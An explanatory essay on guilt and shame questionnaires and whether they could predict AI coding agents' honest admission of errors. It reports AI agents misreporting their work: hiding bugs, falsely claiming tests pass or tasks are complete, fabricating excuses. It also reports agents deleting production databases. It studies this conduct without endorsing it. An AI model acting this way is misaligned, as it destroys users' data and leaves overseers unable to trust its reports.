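# Guilt and Shame Scales for Language Models, and Whether They Predict Honest Admission of Errors

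## Self-blame, error admission and the idea of measuring them in a language model

Guilt-proneness and shame-proneness are fairly stable tendencies to respond to one's own wrongdoing with guilt or with shame. Psychologists measure them by describing a mishap and asking how likely the respondent would be to react in various ways, using questionnaires such as the Guilt and Shame Proneness scale (GASP) and the Test of Self-Conscious Affect (TOSCA-3). In people, some of the scores correlate with whether a person repairs the damage or hides it. Large language models can fill in the same questionnaires, but nobody yet knows whether their answers predict how they report their own mistakes. No published study appears to have compared models' guilt-proneness scores with how the same models handle their own errors, so the evidence has to come from studies that each cover only part of the question.

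### Five reports of one broken test

A coding agent is a language model with permission to edit files and run commands. Suppose a user asks one to speed up a function that reads dates. The agent rewrites the function, runs the project's tests and finds that a test for leap years, which used to pass, now fails. It then has to write a closing message, and it might write any of these:

- "The function is faster, but my rewrite broke the leap-year test. I haven't fixed it yet. The fault is probably in the line that counts February's days."
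- "The function is now about twice as fast."
- "The function is now about twice as fast, and all tests pass."
- "The function is faster. The leap-year test fails because the test runner on this machine is unreliable."
- "I have failed you. I am not fit to work on this code. I have undone everything I did today, and I have probably damaged the other modules too."

The message that names the broken test is an *error admission*, because the agent tells the affected person, accurately and without being caught, that it made a specific error. The bare speed figure and the false "all tests pass" are both *concealment*. With the first, the agent leaves a known error undisclosed, and with the second it denies the error. Blaming the test runner is *externalisation*, which means attributing one's own error to other people or to circumstances. The outpouring is *overcorrection*, a response out of proportion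 to the error. Overcorrection can mean apologising endlessly, confessing to errors one never made or scrapping sound work, and this agent does all three. It also never mentions the leap-year test, so the user learns less from the outpouring than from the plain admission.

Real incidents tend to mix self-blame, admission and concealment. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze and, when questioned, apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". An entry in the AI Incident Database records that the customer, Jason Lemkin, had already complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports and had lied about a unit test. The agent also wrongly told him that it could not restore the database.

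A similar confession followed in April 2026, when a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of a small company, PocketOS, in nine seconds. The founder, lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent listed the rules it had broken "when asked to explain itself", though the Live Science headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, makes the confession sound spontaneous. It is not an error admission by the definition above, because the founder could already see the damage, and it is weak evidence about what the agent would have volunteered.

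Concealment also requires that the model know about the error, which is harder to establish than it sounds. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents built other agents, checked the builders' final reports against the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The nine false claims differ in how strongly they suggest that the model knew. GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run, which could be carelessness. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete, with all citations resolving, one round after a judge had reported no matching citations. The judge's finding was in text the model had already received, which is about the strongest evidence that it knew that an observer can get without looking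 inside the model.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can finish a job correctly and still misdescribe what it observed or produced. Measuring honesty therefore requires comparing the agent's report with the log, whether or not the task succeeded.

### Judging the act and judging the self

The usual distinction between guilt and shame comes from the psychoanalyst H. B. Lewis, who held that shame is directly about the self, while in guilt a person judges what they did or failed to do. *When style meets strategy* (Burgstedt and Hosser, 2026) gives the now standard paraphrases, "I did something bad" for guilt and "I am a bad person" for shame. The two are supposed to produce different urges. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* (Dempsey, 2017) reviews studies in which guilt is associated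 with apologising, confessing and making amends, and shame with wishing to hide or escape. A person's *self-blame style* is a stable tendency to respond to their own errors with guilt, with shame or by shifting the blame.

The distinction rests on attribution theory, which deals with the causes people give for events. *The Intensity of Victimization*, a study of bullied schoolchildren, describes three dimensions of a cause: whether it is internal or external to the person, whether it is stable or varies over time, and whether the person can alter it. Writers on guilt and shame add a fourth, whether the cause is specific to a single act or global to the whole self. Guilt and shame are both internal, but they differ on the other three. Choi (2024), in *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept*, illustrates the difference with insufficient effort, which a person can correct, and lack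 of talent, which a person mostly can't. For the coding agent, "I didn't rerun the tests after my last edit" is internal, specific and changeable, so it fits guilt. "I am not fit to work on this code" is internal, global and fixed, so it fits shame. "The test runner is unreliable" is external, so it fits neither.

(Changeable is an odd word for a deployed model. Its parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next unless the developer retrains it, so "I'll be more careful next time" may be true of the next ten minutes and of nothing after that.)

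Naming the cause of an error is also different from assigning blame for it, and I think this distinction matters more for models than for people.

*Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology*, a study of a rural community, distinguishes causal attributions from blame attributions. A causal attribution is a belief about what led to an outcome. A blame attribution adds a moral judgement, with its implications about intention, foresight and obligation. The study cites evidence that people who see themselves as the cause of a bad event may feel more in control of the future and adjust better, while people who blame themselves are more likely to feel guilt and shame. "My rewrite broke the leap-year test" is a purely causal statement. An agent could make it every time without expressing remorse and still give its user everything an error admission requires. Guilt may be only one of several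 routes to admission.

Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, dispute the mainstream view that guilt concerns an act and shame the whole self. They object that people can feel guilty for being selfish or cowardly, which is a judgement on the self, and ashamed of one narrow defect. They instead link guilt to responsibility for harm and shame to a failure to live up to one's ideal self. They also note that guilty people can deny that they meant it, play down the damage or disparage the victim, while shame sometimes spurs people to put things right. Burgstedt and Hosser likewise separate constructive guilt from a kind that consists of excessive self-blame and rumination. So even in people, these emotions only loosely predict conduct, and one can't infer the emotion from the conduct. The agent that didn't mention the leap-year test might have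 been showing something like shame, or it might just have written a short summary.

### Why an assistant talks as if it felt guilty

Developers build an AI assistant in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Predicting this well takes some grasp of how people behave, because "a character consumed by guilt makes different choices than one who feels vindicated" (*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic, 2026). In *post-training*, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model so that the assistant's replies are more helpful and accurate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the resulting assistant as a character, selected and refined from the many that the model learned to simulate in pretraining. No developer can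 specify how that character should act in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people, including that they apologize when they break things at work. An assistant that says it is mortified by a failed test is therefore roughly what we should expect from this training, whether or not it feels anything.

Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional language. They note that some emotional language, such as the distress Google's Gemini models express over hard coding tasks, seems to get in the way of the work. They also describe OpenAI's o3 claiming to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have miscopied a number from the screen. A person might give this excuse, but o3 has no hands or laptop, so it was admitting to an error it could not have made.

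Some experimental evidence supports the picture. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity detect emotional content as well before post-training as after it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that when researchers trained models further on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits carried over to the assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for 171 emotion words and extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's internal activity. The direction for "guilty" most strongly promotes the words "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". Five words are crude evidence, but they give no sign that this direction separates guilt from shame, as the questionnaires require.

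Researchers disagree about how much such directions reveal. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story protocol by averaging word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word the same way in every context. This crude method identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Reading an emotion off a model's activity therefore shows little beyond word association. Intervention provides stronger evidence, because Claude's preferences and rate of misbehaviour also changed when Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened certain emotion directions.

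### What a good test has to do

Psychologists check several properties of a questionnaire before they trust it. One is *reliability*, the degree to which it gives the same result when someone takes it again and its items agree with one another. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms, then 64, then 73 within a minute is unreliable. For questionnaires, the usual measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. *The relationship between impulsivity and shame and guilt proneness* (Sanchez, Clark and Fields, 2019) reports correlations above 0.71 between repeated sittings of the Adult Self-Report, a broad survey of psychological problems.

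*Construct validity* is how far a test measures the trait it is named after. A mathematics exam full of long word problems may mostly measure reading when the pupil is new to the language. That pupil could get the same low mark every week, which would make the exam reliable, but the teacher could still misjudge the pupil's mathematical ability.

*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts behaviour outside the test. A driving test has it if people who pass with few faults go on to have fewer accidents. Researchers often rely on weaker evidence. Sanchez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between students' shame-proneness and their anxious and depressive problems, but the students reported both on questionnaires in the same study. The correlation shows that the two sets of answers are related, but not that either would forecast what a student does after breaking something.

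### From a questionnaire to a broken test

A guilt or shame scale can help predict a model's honesty only if three claims hold, each of which depends on the one before.

A model's guilt score can be interpreted only if it stays roughly the same when someone reorders the options or rewords the instructions.

The answers must then reflect a disposition. A model's training text includes many accounts of how decent people respond after hurting a friend, so it could give the decent answer every time without any tendency to act that way itself. Dempsey borrows a demanding standard from the psychologist Harold Kelley: a response can be credited to the person rather than the situation if it recurs whenever the situation does, extends across similar situations and appears even where most people would not respond that way. Scenarios in which nearly everyone would feel guilty can't meet the last condition.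 By the same reasoning, if every model professes guilt over a forgotten lunch date, the item can't be used to distinguish between them.

Finally, the disposition must show in what the model does after a real error, when a user is waiting for its report and the log records what happened. This is the claim that matters in practice, and testing it requires behaviour that varies between models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) ran fourteen agent set-ups through small coding jobs and found that, in 12 runs, most of them never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut. That leaves little variation for a questionnaire to predict. The set-ups differed sharply when a user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Some never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while others did so in all six replies. A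 scale might predict that difference, although caving in to a user is not the same as hiding an error.

None of the three claims requires consciousness. A thing can have a disposition without feeling anything, as glass is fragile but feels nothing when it breaks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a model's persona as the lasting characteristics that, together with the situation, predict its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people experiencing an emotion, and they stress that these imply no subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is more cautious, holding that the best current evidence supports emotion concepts but not complete artificial emotions. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* makes a comparison with Hamlet, whose psychology readers discuss without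 supposing that he exists. They can ask whether Hamlet would tend to admit a mistake and look for the answer in what he does.

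## How guilt and shame scales work and what they predict in people

### Sixteen mishaps and four scores

The GASP has sixteen items, each briefly describing a mishap and one possible reaction to it. Respondents imagine themselves in the situation and rate how likely they would be to react that way, from 1 ("very unlikely") through 4 ("about 50% likely") to 7 ("very likely"). Cohen (2011), in *Guilt and Shame Proneness Scale (GASP)*, sorts the items into four subscales of four. Two subscales cover judgements. *Guilt–negative behaviour evaluation* means feeling bad about what one did, and *shame–negative self-evaluation* means feeling bad about who one is. The other two cover what the person does next. *Guilt–repair* means resolving to behave better, and *shame–withdraw* means getting away from the situation or the people in it.

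A subscale's score is the sum or average of its four ratings. The table below shows scores for an invented respondent, Ines, and, for comparison, the average scores of 459 students, most of them Australian, who took the GASP for *Guilt, Shame and Academic Misconduct* (Curtis, 2023).

| Subscale | One of its items, paraphrased | Ines's four ratings | Ines's average | Students' average (Curtis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
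| Guilt–negative behaviour evaluation | You spill wine on a colleague's new carpet and hide the stain under a chair. Would you find your behaviour pathetic? | 5, 7, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 5.58 |
| Guilt–repair | You argue hard for a view, then realise you were wrong, though nobody else does. Would you think more carefully before speaking? | 6, 7, 5, 5 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Shame–negative self-evaluation | Your boss tells your colleagues that your bad presentation lost a contract. Would you feel incompetent? | 6, 7, 6, 6 | 6.25 | 6.00 |
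| Shame–withdraw | Your boss catches you taking office supplies home. Would you quit? | 2, 1, 5, 1 | 2.25 | 3.21 |

Ines judges herself harshly but rarely withdraws. Her two shame scores average 4.25, the same as for someone who scored 4.25 on both scales. That person would be far less self-critical than the typical student and more inclined to withdraw.

Cohen's scoring key doesn't combine the two shame subscales into one score. In *Introducing the GASP Scale* (2011), Cohen and three colleagues report that these subscales correlated only weakly and related differently to unethical decisions. They consider measuring them separately an important advantage over older tests. Curtis's data support this separation. Negative self-evaluation correlated 0.55 and 0.51 with the two guilt subscales but only 0.11 with withdrawal, the other shame subscale, so the students' answers set withdrawal apart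 from the other three subscales more than they separated guilt from shame. Cohen also advises against entering all four subscales into one regression, because predictors that overlap this much can mask each other's effects.

None of the sixteen reactions involves telling anyone what happened. The repair items are all resolutions for the future, such as attending school more responsibly or keeping secrets better. A respondent could rate all of them 7 and still never tell the friend whose secret they gave away. Finding out whether people with high guilt scores are more likely to admit errors therefore takes data beyond the wording of the items.

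### Private guilt and public shame

Every guilt item describes a misdeed that stays private, such as keeping extra change that the salesclerk doesn't notice or telling a lie that the listeners never discover. In every shame item, someone else knows about the misdeed. For example, a teacher tells the whole class about it, or a colleague confronts the respondent over a mistake that someone else took the blame for.

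The scale's design, by Cohen and her colleagues, matches an old view that guilt is a private emotion and shame a public one. Dempsey cites some support for this view from a study in which public exposure of either wrongdoing or incompetence was linked more to shame than to guilt. *Negative Self-evaluation and Withdrawal Behaviour Tendency in Shame* (Min, 2019) attributes a standard objection to June Tangney, who led the development of the TOSCA, and two colleagues. They hold that both emotions are social, and that the same situation makes some people feel guilty and others ashamed, whether or not anyone is watching.

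If Tangney is right, the GASP confounds the type of emotion with whether anyone finds out about the misdeed, so a researcher can't tell which one produced the scores. A man who feels terrible about his misdeeds only when someone finds out will rate the guilt items low and the shame items high. He looks shame-prone, but he might have reported just as much guilt as shame over the exposed misdeeds if the questionnaire had offered him the option. A researcher could separate the two by writing a private and a public version of each misdeed and offering the same guilt and shame reactions for both.

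The confound also affects how well the scores could predict admission. An error admission by definition comes before anyone has caught the person, and only the guilt items describe that situation. The withdrawal items describe what people do after exposure, and someone who fakes illness after being criticized in public may or may not have hidden the mistake beforehand. The coding agent writing its closing message about the leap-year test has not yet been caught, as in the guilt items, while the agents that confessed to deleting databases when questioned already had been, as in the shame items.

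### How well the items agree

Four items make a short test. To check whether they agree with one another, psychologists usually calculate Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of people's answers to item $i$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores. The totals are more spread out when people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too. With four items that each have a variance of 2, the totals have a variance of 8 if the answers are unrelated, which gives an alpha of 0, and 32 if they are perfectly correlated, which gives an alpha of 1. A variance of 16 gives an alpha of 0.67, which is fairly typical of a GASP subscale.

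Published values vary a good deal. Min gives 0.61 to 0.71 for the original studies, and Curtis found 0.61 to 0.70. The highest figures here, 0.70 to 0.84, come from Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Dysregulation-Mediated Associations Between Guilt Proneness, Shame Proneness, and Internet Gaming Disorder*, who surveyed 8,552 Chinese medical students and also confirmed that the items fall into four groups. The lowest come from Yuan, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Differential associations between childhood maltreatment types and borderline personality disorder*. Among 144 young women in Pittsburgh they found 0.54 for guilt–repair, 0.55 for shame–withdraw, 0.69 for negative behaviour evaluation and 0.72 for negative self-evaluation. (Their text swaps the words "guilt" and "shame" when it describes the subscales, but their table names them correctly.)

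Yuan and colleagues call these values unsatisfactory, but *Guilt and Shame Proneness Scale Adaptation and Psychometric Properties in Spanish Population* treats anything above 0.55 as adequate for such a short scenario test. Both positions are defensible. With four items of equal variance, an alpha of 0.54 means that the average correlation between two items is about 0.23. Eight items with the same average correlation would reach 0.70, so the low alpha is partly due to the test's length. But a researcher who wants to rank individuals has only the four items, and at an alpha of 0.54 nearly half of the variation in scores is noise.

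Alpha can also be high because some people answer "likely" to every item, whatever it describes, which makes their answers consistent. Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it doesn't measure whether scores stay stable over time. For repeated sittings, Min reports correlations of 0.85 for the TOSCA-3's shame scale and 0.75 for its guilt scale.

### Several reactions to the same mishap

The TOSCA-3 is the more widely used of the two questionnaires. Its short version has eleven scenarios, each with four reactions, and the respondent rates all four from 1 to 5. In one scenario, the respondent has broken something at work and hidden it. The guilt reaction is to feel anxious and decide to fix it or find someone who can, and the shame reaction is to think about quitting. Each scenario also has a reaction for externalisation, such as blaming the manufacturer of the broken object, and one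 for detachment (shrugging the matter off), such as thinking that accidents happen.

This layout avoids the GASP's confound because guilt and shame are reactions to the same event with the same audience. It also produces a score for externalisation. The GASP's lack of one may be a serious gap, because Curtis cites a study in which externalising blame predicted cheating more strongly than guilt-proneness or shame-proneness did. However, the TOSCA-3 merges the two kinds of shame that the GASP separates. Dempsey cites a count of the TOSCA's shame items in which nine express low self-esteem and four express a wish to hide or escape. Ines, who criticises herself but does not withdraw, would probably get a fairly high shame score on the TOSCA-3, and a reader could not tell from that score whether she withdraws.

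Its guilt scale has attracted more criticism. Dempsey points out that none of its items expresses a wish to confess, although much of the literature treats confession as a hallmark of guilt. A person who would respond to the broken object by confessing might rate the anxious-repair option low, and so get a lower guilt score for being honest. She also suspects a ceiling effect, with most people scoring near the top, and the averages support this. In *What do the TOSCA guilt and shame scales really measure* (Giner-Sorolla, Piazza and Espinosa, 2011), students averaged about 4.2 out of 5 on guilt and about 3.1 on shame.

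The larger dispute is whether the guilt scale measures guilt. Many of its items describe making amends, and earlier analyses found that these items distinguish it from the shame scale more than the items about remorse do. TOSCA guilt scores also correlate only weakly with how often people say they feel guilty. Tangney and Ronda Dearing answer that ordinary people use "guilt" and "shame" interchangeably, so a good guilt scale needn't match how people use the word. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues reply that this confusion should affect both scales alike. Yet TOSCA shame scores predict both chronic guilt and chronic shame, while TOSCA guilt scores predict hardly any feeling.

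Two experiments tested the question on students who believed they had just done something wrong. In the first, British students rated a job applicant and then received false feedback that their ratings showed "subtle, almost overt prejudice". They reported their feelings, and then a different experimenter in another room asked them to divide £200,000 of an organisation's money among eight causes, some of which served the minorities they were said to be prejudiced against.

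Among the 40 students who were told they were biased against a Black or Muslim applicant, those with higher TOSCA guilt scores gave more to the minority causes. The standardised coefficient was 0.43, meaning that a student one standard deviation higher in guilt gave 0.43 standard deviations more, with shame scores held constant. But guilt scores had almost no relation to how guilty the students felt (a correlation of 0.03). Shame scores correlated 0.44 with how ashamed they felt, but had no reliable relation to how much they gave. In the second experiment, the coefficient for guilt fell to 0.30 and just missed statistical significance, while students with higher shame scores gave clearly less (−0.52).

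The TOSCA guilt scale seems to measure something closer to readiness to make amends than to remorse. These experiments recorded what people did, which is rare in this literature, but the samples were small and mostly female. In the first experiment, the researchers moved the students who had been told they were biased against a lesbian applicant into the comparison group after seeing that these students felt little remorse. The students also completed the TOSCA after the behaviour it supposedly predicted. Making amends also required little of the students, because they were giving away someone else's money after an experimenter had already confronted them, and they had nothing to confess.

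A scale of readiness to repair harm might be more useful for predicting behaviour than a scale of remorse, but its items overlap with that behaviour. Piazza and Giner-Sorolla (2011), in *Self-report scale for differentiating state experiences of guilt and shame*, advise leaving such items out of their questionnaire when the outcome is actual behaviour, because rating an action beforehand might make people more likely to take it.

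Guilt scales may partly measure how strict a person's moral standards are. Dempsey cites a study in which TOSCA guilt correlated more strongly with moral standards than with feeling guilty. Min reports that in the original studies, the GASP's two guilt subscales correlated 0.57 and 0.43 with conventional morality, but only 0.37 and 0.33 with concern for others. *The Moralizing Effect* (Sirgiovanni, Smolenski and colleagues, 2023) describes two online experiments, each with a little over 100 people, who judged the fatal stabbing of an intruder. The killer was the participant in one experiment and a stranger in the other. People with higher guilt scores assigned more blame in both, so this tendency isn't specific to one's own errors.

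### From questionnaire scores to misconduct

In the original validation studies, reported in *Introducing the GASP Scale*, people who scored higher on either guilt subscale or on negative self-evaluation made fewer unethical decisions, but people who scored higher on withdrawal did not. Min adds that people with higher negative self-evaluation scores were less willing to use dishonest negotiating tactics, such as misrepresenting the facts, while those with higher withdrawal scores were more willing. This is the closest the validation work described here comes to measuring lying, but deceiving an opponent for advantage is quite different from failing to report a mistake to someone who depends on you.

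In Curtis's study, students read descriptions of eight kinds of academic misconduct, such as copying a sentence and presenting it as a paraphrase, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to do each one. Their intentions correlated −0.37 with guilt–negative behaviour evaluation, −0.30 with shame–negative self-evaluation and −0.28 with guilt–repair. The correlation with withdrawal was 0.09 and not significant. A correlation of −0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variance in students' intentions. The usual correction for noise in both measures, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of their alphas, strengthens it to about −0.51.

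The same students also rated how guilty they would feel about each kind of misconduct if they got away with it. These ratings of specific acts correlated −0.61 with intentions and predicted them much better than any subscale of the GASP, a general questionnaire. Together with anticipated shame, they statistically accounted for the whole relation between the two guilt subscales and intentions. Some of their advantage over the GASP probably comes from the layout, because students rated their guilt and their intentions one after the other for the same act.

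Curtis measured students' intentions to cheat rather than actual cheating. He argues that intentions predict behaviour well and that students under-report actual misconduct, which is fair, but the intentions are also self-reported. Findings on cheating itself are less consistent. Of the earlier studies that Curtis reviews, one found that guilt-proneness but not shame-proneness was associated with less cheating, and another found that impulsivity was a better predictor than either. Sirgiovanni and colleagues object more broadly that most of the research crediting guilt with good conduct relies on hypothetical or self-reported actions. Some of the evidence linking shame to crime is an exception because it comes from arrest records.

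This evidence also may not apply to admitting errors, because guilt-proneness could reduce deliberate cheating without affecting whether people report accidents. A student who expects to feel guilty about plagiarising can avoid the guilt by not doing it, but a programmer who breaks a test by accident didn't choose to break it. Expected guilt can only affect what the programmer does next, and admitting the error might relieve the guilt or make it worse.

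### Telling someone about a medical error

Medicine is a natural place to look for the missing evidence, because doctors make serious mistakes that others may never notice. For *Promoting a culture of sharing the error* (2022), Asakawa, Imafuku and colleagues interviewed 22 second-year resident physicians at two Japanese hospitals about errors that had affected them deeply. The residents described feeling shame when they imagined what colleagues thought of them, and guilt when they thought about the patient. Their guilt was stronger when the outcome for the patient was worse.

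Immediately after the error, the residents were too upset to tell anyone. Once they had calmed down, they weighed the benefits and risks of confiding in particular people. They told peers because they wanted acceptance without judgement, and senior residents because they wanted empathy and advice. They told attending doctors and formal mentors much less, and some residents told nobody else. Later, many had mixed feelings about presenting the error at an informal conference where colleagues could learn from it.

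This kind of disclosure differs from admitting an error to the person affected, who here is the patient. In these hospitals, a safety committee discussed errors before anyone explained them to patients and families. A resident who told a friend everything and the attending doctor nothing would have found relief without informing the people who could act on the error. Residents seem to have chosen whom to tell based at least as much on how they expected that person to react as on the emotion they felt. All of them had volunteered to talk about their errors and had attended an error conference, so the most secretive doctors were probably absent. Because none of them took a guilt or shame questionnaire, the study can't show whether guilt-prone doctors disclose more.

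The interviews also show that real remorse fits the subscales poorly. One resident, who had endangered a patient with inappropriate care, said, "I was an irresponsible person". Asakawa and colleagues classify this as guilt because the resident was thinking of the patient, but the usual definition would make it shame because it is a judgement on the self. The same resident thought that their own death would have been better than the patient's. In the GASP's terms, that thought is both guilt and shame, and it goes far beyond any useful repair.

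### When shame leads to repair and guilt goes too far

The evidence that guilt leads people to make amends while shame leads them to hide comes mostly from studies of traits with the TOSCA. Studies that provoke shame in a particular situation often find a different pattern. Dempsey reviews experiments by Ilona de Hooge and colleagues in which people who felt ashamed approached others and behaved more helpfully, provided that the shame concerned the task at hand and that they could restore a good view of themselves without much risk. In a meta-analysis by Colin Wayne Leach and Atilla Cidam, which Dempsey also cites, the best single predictor of a constructive response to shame was how repairable the failure was. When people could do little about the failure, shame led to avoidance.

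This might explain some of the contradictions, but not all of them. The students in Giner-Sorolla and colleagues' second experiment had an easy way to make amends, and the shame-prone among them still gave less. One explanation is that shame-proneness differs from a passing episode of shame. A person who often feels ashamed may have learned to expect that nothing will help, even when something would. A broken leap-year test is very easy to repair, so going by Leach and Cidam's result, shame over it should lead the person to fix it. But the person might not mention the breakage, because someone who wants to restore a good image can do so by quietly repairing the damage.

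Whether people blame others also matters. Dempsey cites a study of prison inmates in which those who felt shame about their crimes and did not blame others had lower rates of reoffending. Shame and blaming others (externalisation) often go together, so researchers who measure only shame may attribute harm to it that comes from externalisation.

Guilt can also be excessive. Tamara Ferguson and Susan Crowley added a fifth reaction to the TOSCA scenarios to measure *ruminative guilt*, which is close to overcorrection, with items such as "You cannot apologize enough" and one about bending over backwards for months to make up for a lapse. Scores on it correlated with anxiety, depression and how often people felt guilty, but not with scores on the ordinary TOSCA guilt scale. Ferguson and colleagues also found that children who reported guilt in situations where most children would feel none had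 more symptoms of anxiety and depression, while guilt in situations that warranted it was unrelated to these symptoms. A standard guilt score therefore doesn't show whether someone apologises once and fixes the problem or never stops apologising, and neither the GASP nor the TOSCA-3 includes scenarios in which no guilt is warranted.

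## Giving a self-blame scale to a language model and checking that its answers are stable

To give the GASP to a language model, a researcher must rewrite its items, choose the instructions, and decide how to present the items and score the replies. Any of these choices can change the result, sometimes by most of the scale's range. Even a stable score may have little to do with guilt or shame, because a model can produce one by recognising the questionnaire, giving socially desirable answers or favouring high numbers.

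### Rewriting the stained carpet

The GASP is written for someone with a body, a job and colleagues. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, gave models the original wording anyway, reasoning that psychologists had validated those exact words and a paraphrase might measure something else. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, made small changes to the questionnaires they used, such as replacing "over the past week" with "over your recent interactions with users".

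Many GASP items need more than that. One is about hiding a wine stain on a colleague's carpet. A version for a coding agent might read: "While tidying a user's project, you overwrite one of their files and leave this out of your summary. How likely is it that you would find your behaviour pathetic?"

The rewrite keeps the accident, the cover-up, the secrecy and the reaction, but the answer may mean something different. Losing a file can be worse than staining a carpet, so more guilt may be warranted. Reporting changes is also part of a coding agent's job, and its developer may have trained it to do that. A high rating could then reflect that training on summaries rather than a general tendency. The new item also describes almost the same conduct that the researcher hopes to predict, an overlap that Piazza and Giner-Sorolla advise against. Finally, a model might reject the premise because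 it "would never" leave the file out. If it may only reply with a number, a rating of 1 could mean either that it wouldn't feel bad or that it wouldn't have left the file out.

Withdrawal items are even harder to adapt. A person caught taking office supplies can quit, but a deployed assistant can't resign, so a low rating may only reflect that inability. Ending the conversation is perhaps the closest equivalent, for models that can, but the model loses nothing comparable to a salary. Giving the same models both the original and the rewritten version of every item provides a partial check. If the models that score high on the originals score low on the rewrites, the two versions don't measure the same thing.

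### Running the questionnaire

The researcher next chooses a *system prompt*, the text placed before a conversation to set the model's role. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) puts a short description of a fictional person before each question, while Khadangi and colleagues told models that they were therapy clients. Either choice is reasonable for studying role-play, but someone who wants to predict how a coding agent reports a broken test should use that agent's own system prompt. Otherwise, the questionnaire answers and the behaviour may come from two different characters.

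Presentation matters too. Vasiliuk and colleagues asked every item separately, with no memory of the previous ones. Khadangi and colleagues compared one question per turn within a continuing conversation against the whole form in a single message. *CAPE* (2025) expresses the difference as a formula:

$$r_t = f(q_t, H_{t-1})$$

A model's response to a scale item depends on the item and on any earlier questions and answers in the conversation. If the model has just rated one guilt item 6, it may rate the next one 6 because of that answer. The ratings will then agree across items, and Cronbach's alpha will be high, even if the first 6 was arbitrary. Giving each item in a fresh conversation removes the earlier answers.

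Models usually choose their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. The researcher can sample the same question many times and average the ratings, or read the probability $p_k$ that the model assigns to each rating $k$ and calculate the expected rating:

$$\bar{r} = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k\,p_k$$

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to a rating of 5, 35% to 6 and 25% to 7. Its expected rating is 5.85, but at a temperature of zero it will answer 5 every time, so a single answer doesn't show the uncertainty that is visible in the probabilities. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference between averages calculated from the probabilities and averages from repeated sampling over a large number of runs. Providers of commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities,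 so researchers have to use repeated sampling instead.

Some models decline to answer. Researchers should record refusals separately, because coding them as the lowest rating would make a model that refuses shame questions look free of shame. Khadangi and colleagues left a session out of their averages when the model declined all seven items of an anxiety questionnaire. But if a model answers the guilt items and refuses the shame items, leaving out the refusals also distorts the comparison, so researchers should report the number of refusals for each subscale.

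The last step is scoring, and here the GASP's four subscales need to stay separate.

### A GASP total for GPT-3.5

Huang, Lam and colleagues gave the GASP to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, at least ten times with the items in shuffled order. They report a single total for the sixteen items, which averaged 81.3 with a standard deviation of 9.7. The Australian students in Curtis's study would total about 82.3, which is close to the model's average.

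The resemblance could easily be accidental, because a pooled total can't distinguish between different patterns of answers. A respondent who rates every item about 5 gets a total of 81, and so does one who averages 6.2 on the guilt and self-evaluation subscales and 1.7 on withdrawal. The first thinks they would more likely than not quit their job over stolen stationery, while the second hardly ever withdraws.

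The researchers then asked the model to imagine itself in situations known to make people feel guilty, such as breaking promises to its children, and gave it the GASP again. The total fell by 2.6, which was not a significant change. They interpret this as the model's failure to connect one guilty situation with others. But the GASP measures a lasting tendency, and imagining a broken promise shouldn't immediately make a person more guilt-prone. A good trait scale should therefore give a stable score here, although a model that ignored the situation would produce the same result.

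Scores on a checklist of current feelings did change. The checklist's negative half is scored from 10 to 50, and guilt situations raised the average from 13.6 to 26.7 in people and from 10.0 to 37.0 in GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose by only 2.9. Mixtral-8x22B's barely rose, although its score for positive feelings dropped by 28.9. The models' answers evidently reflected the fact that broken promises make people feel bad, and GPT-4's increase was about twice as large as people's. The guilt reported for an imagined situation therefore depends heavily on the model, but this experiment can't show whether those differences reflect dispositions or habits of filling in checklists.

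### Language models as therapy clients

Khadangi and colleagues tested newer models with a protocol they call PsAIch. Using the consumer apps for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, they told each model that it was a therapy client and the researcher was its therapist. The therapist offered reassurance and asked open questions about the client's past, relationships and failures. The models then filled in many questionnaires in the same role, including the Trauma-Related Shame Inventory, which has 24 items and a maximum score of 72.

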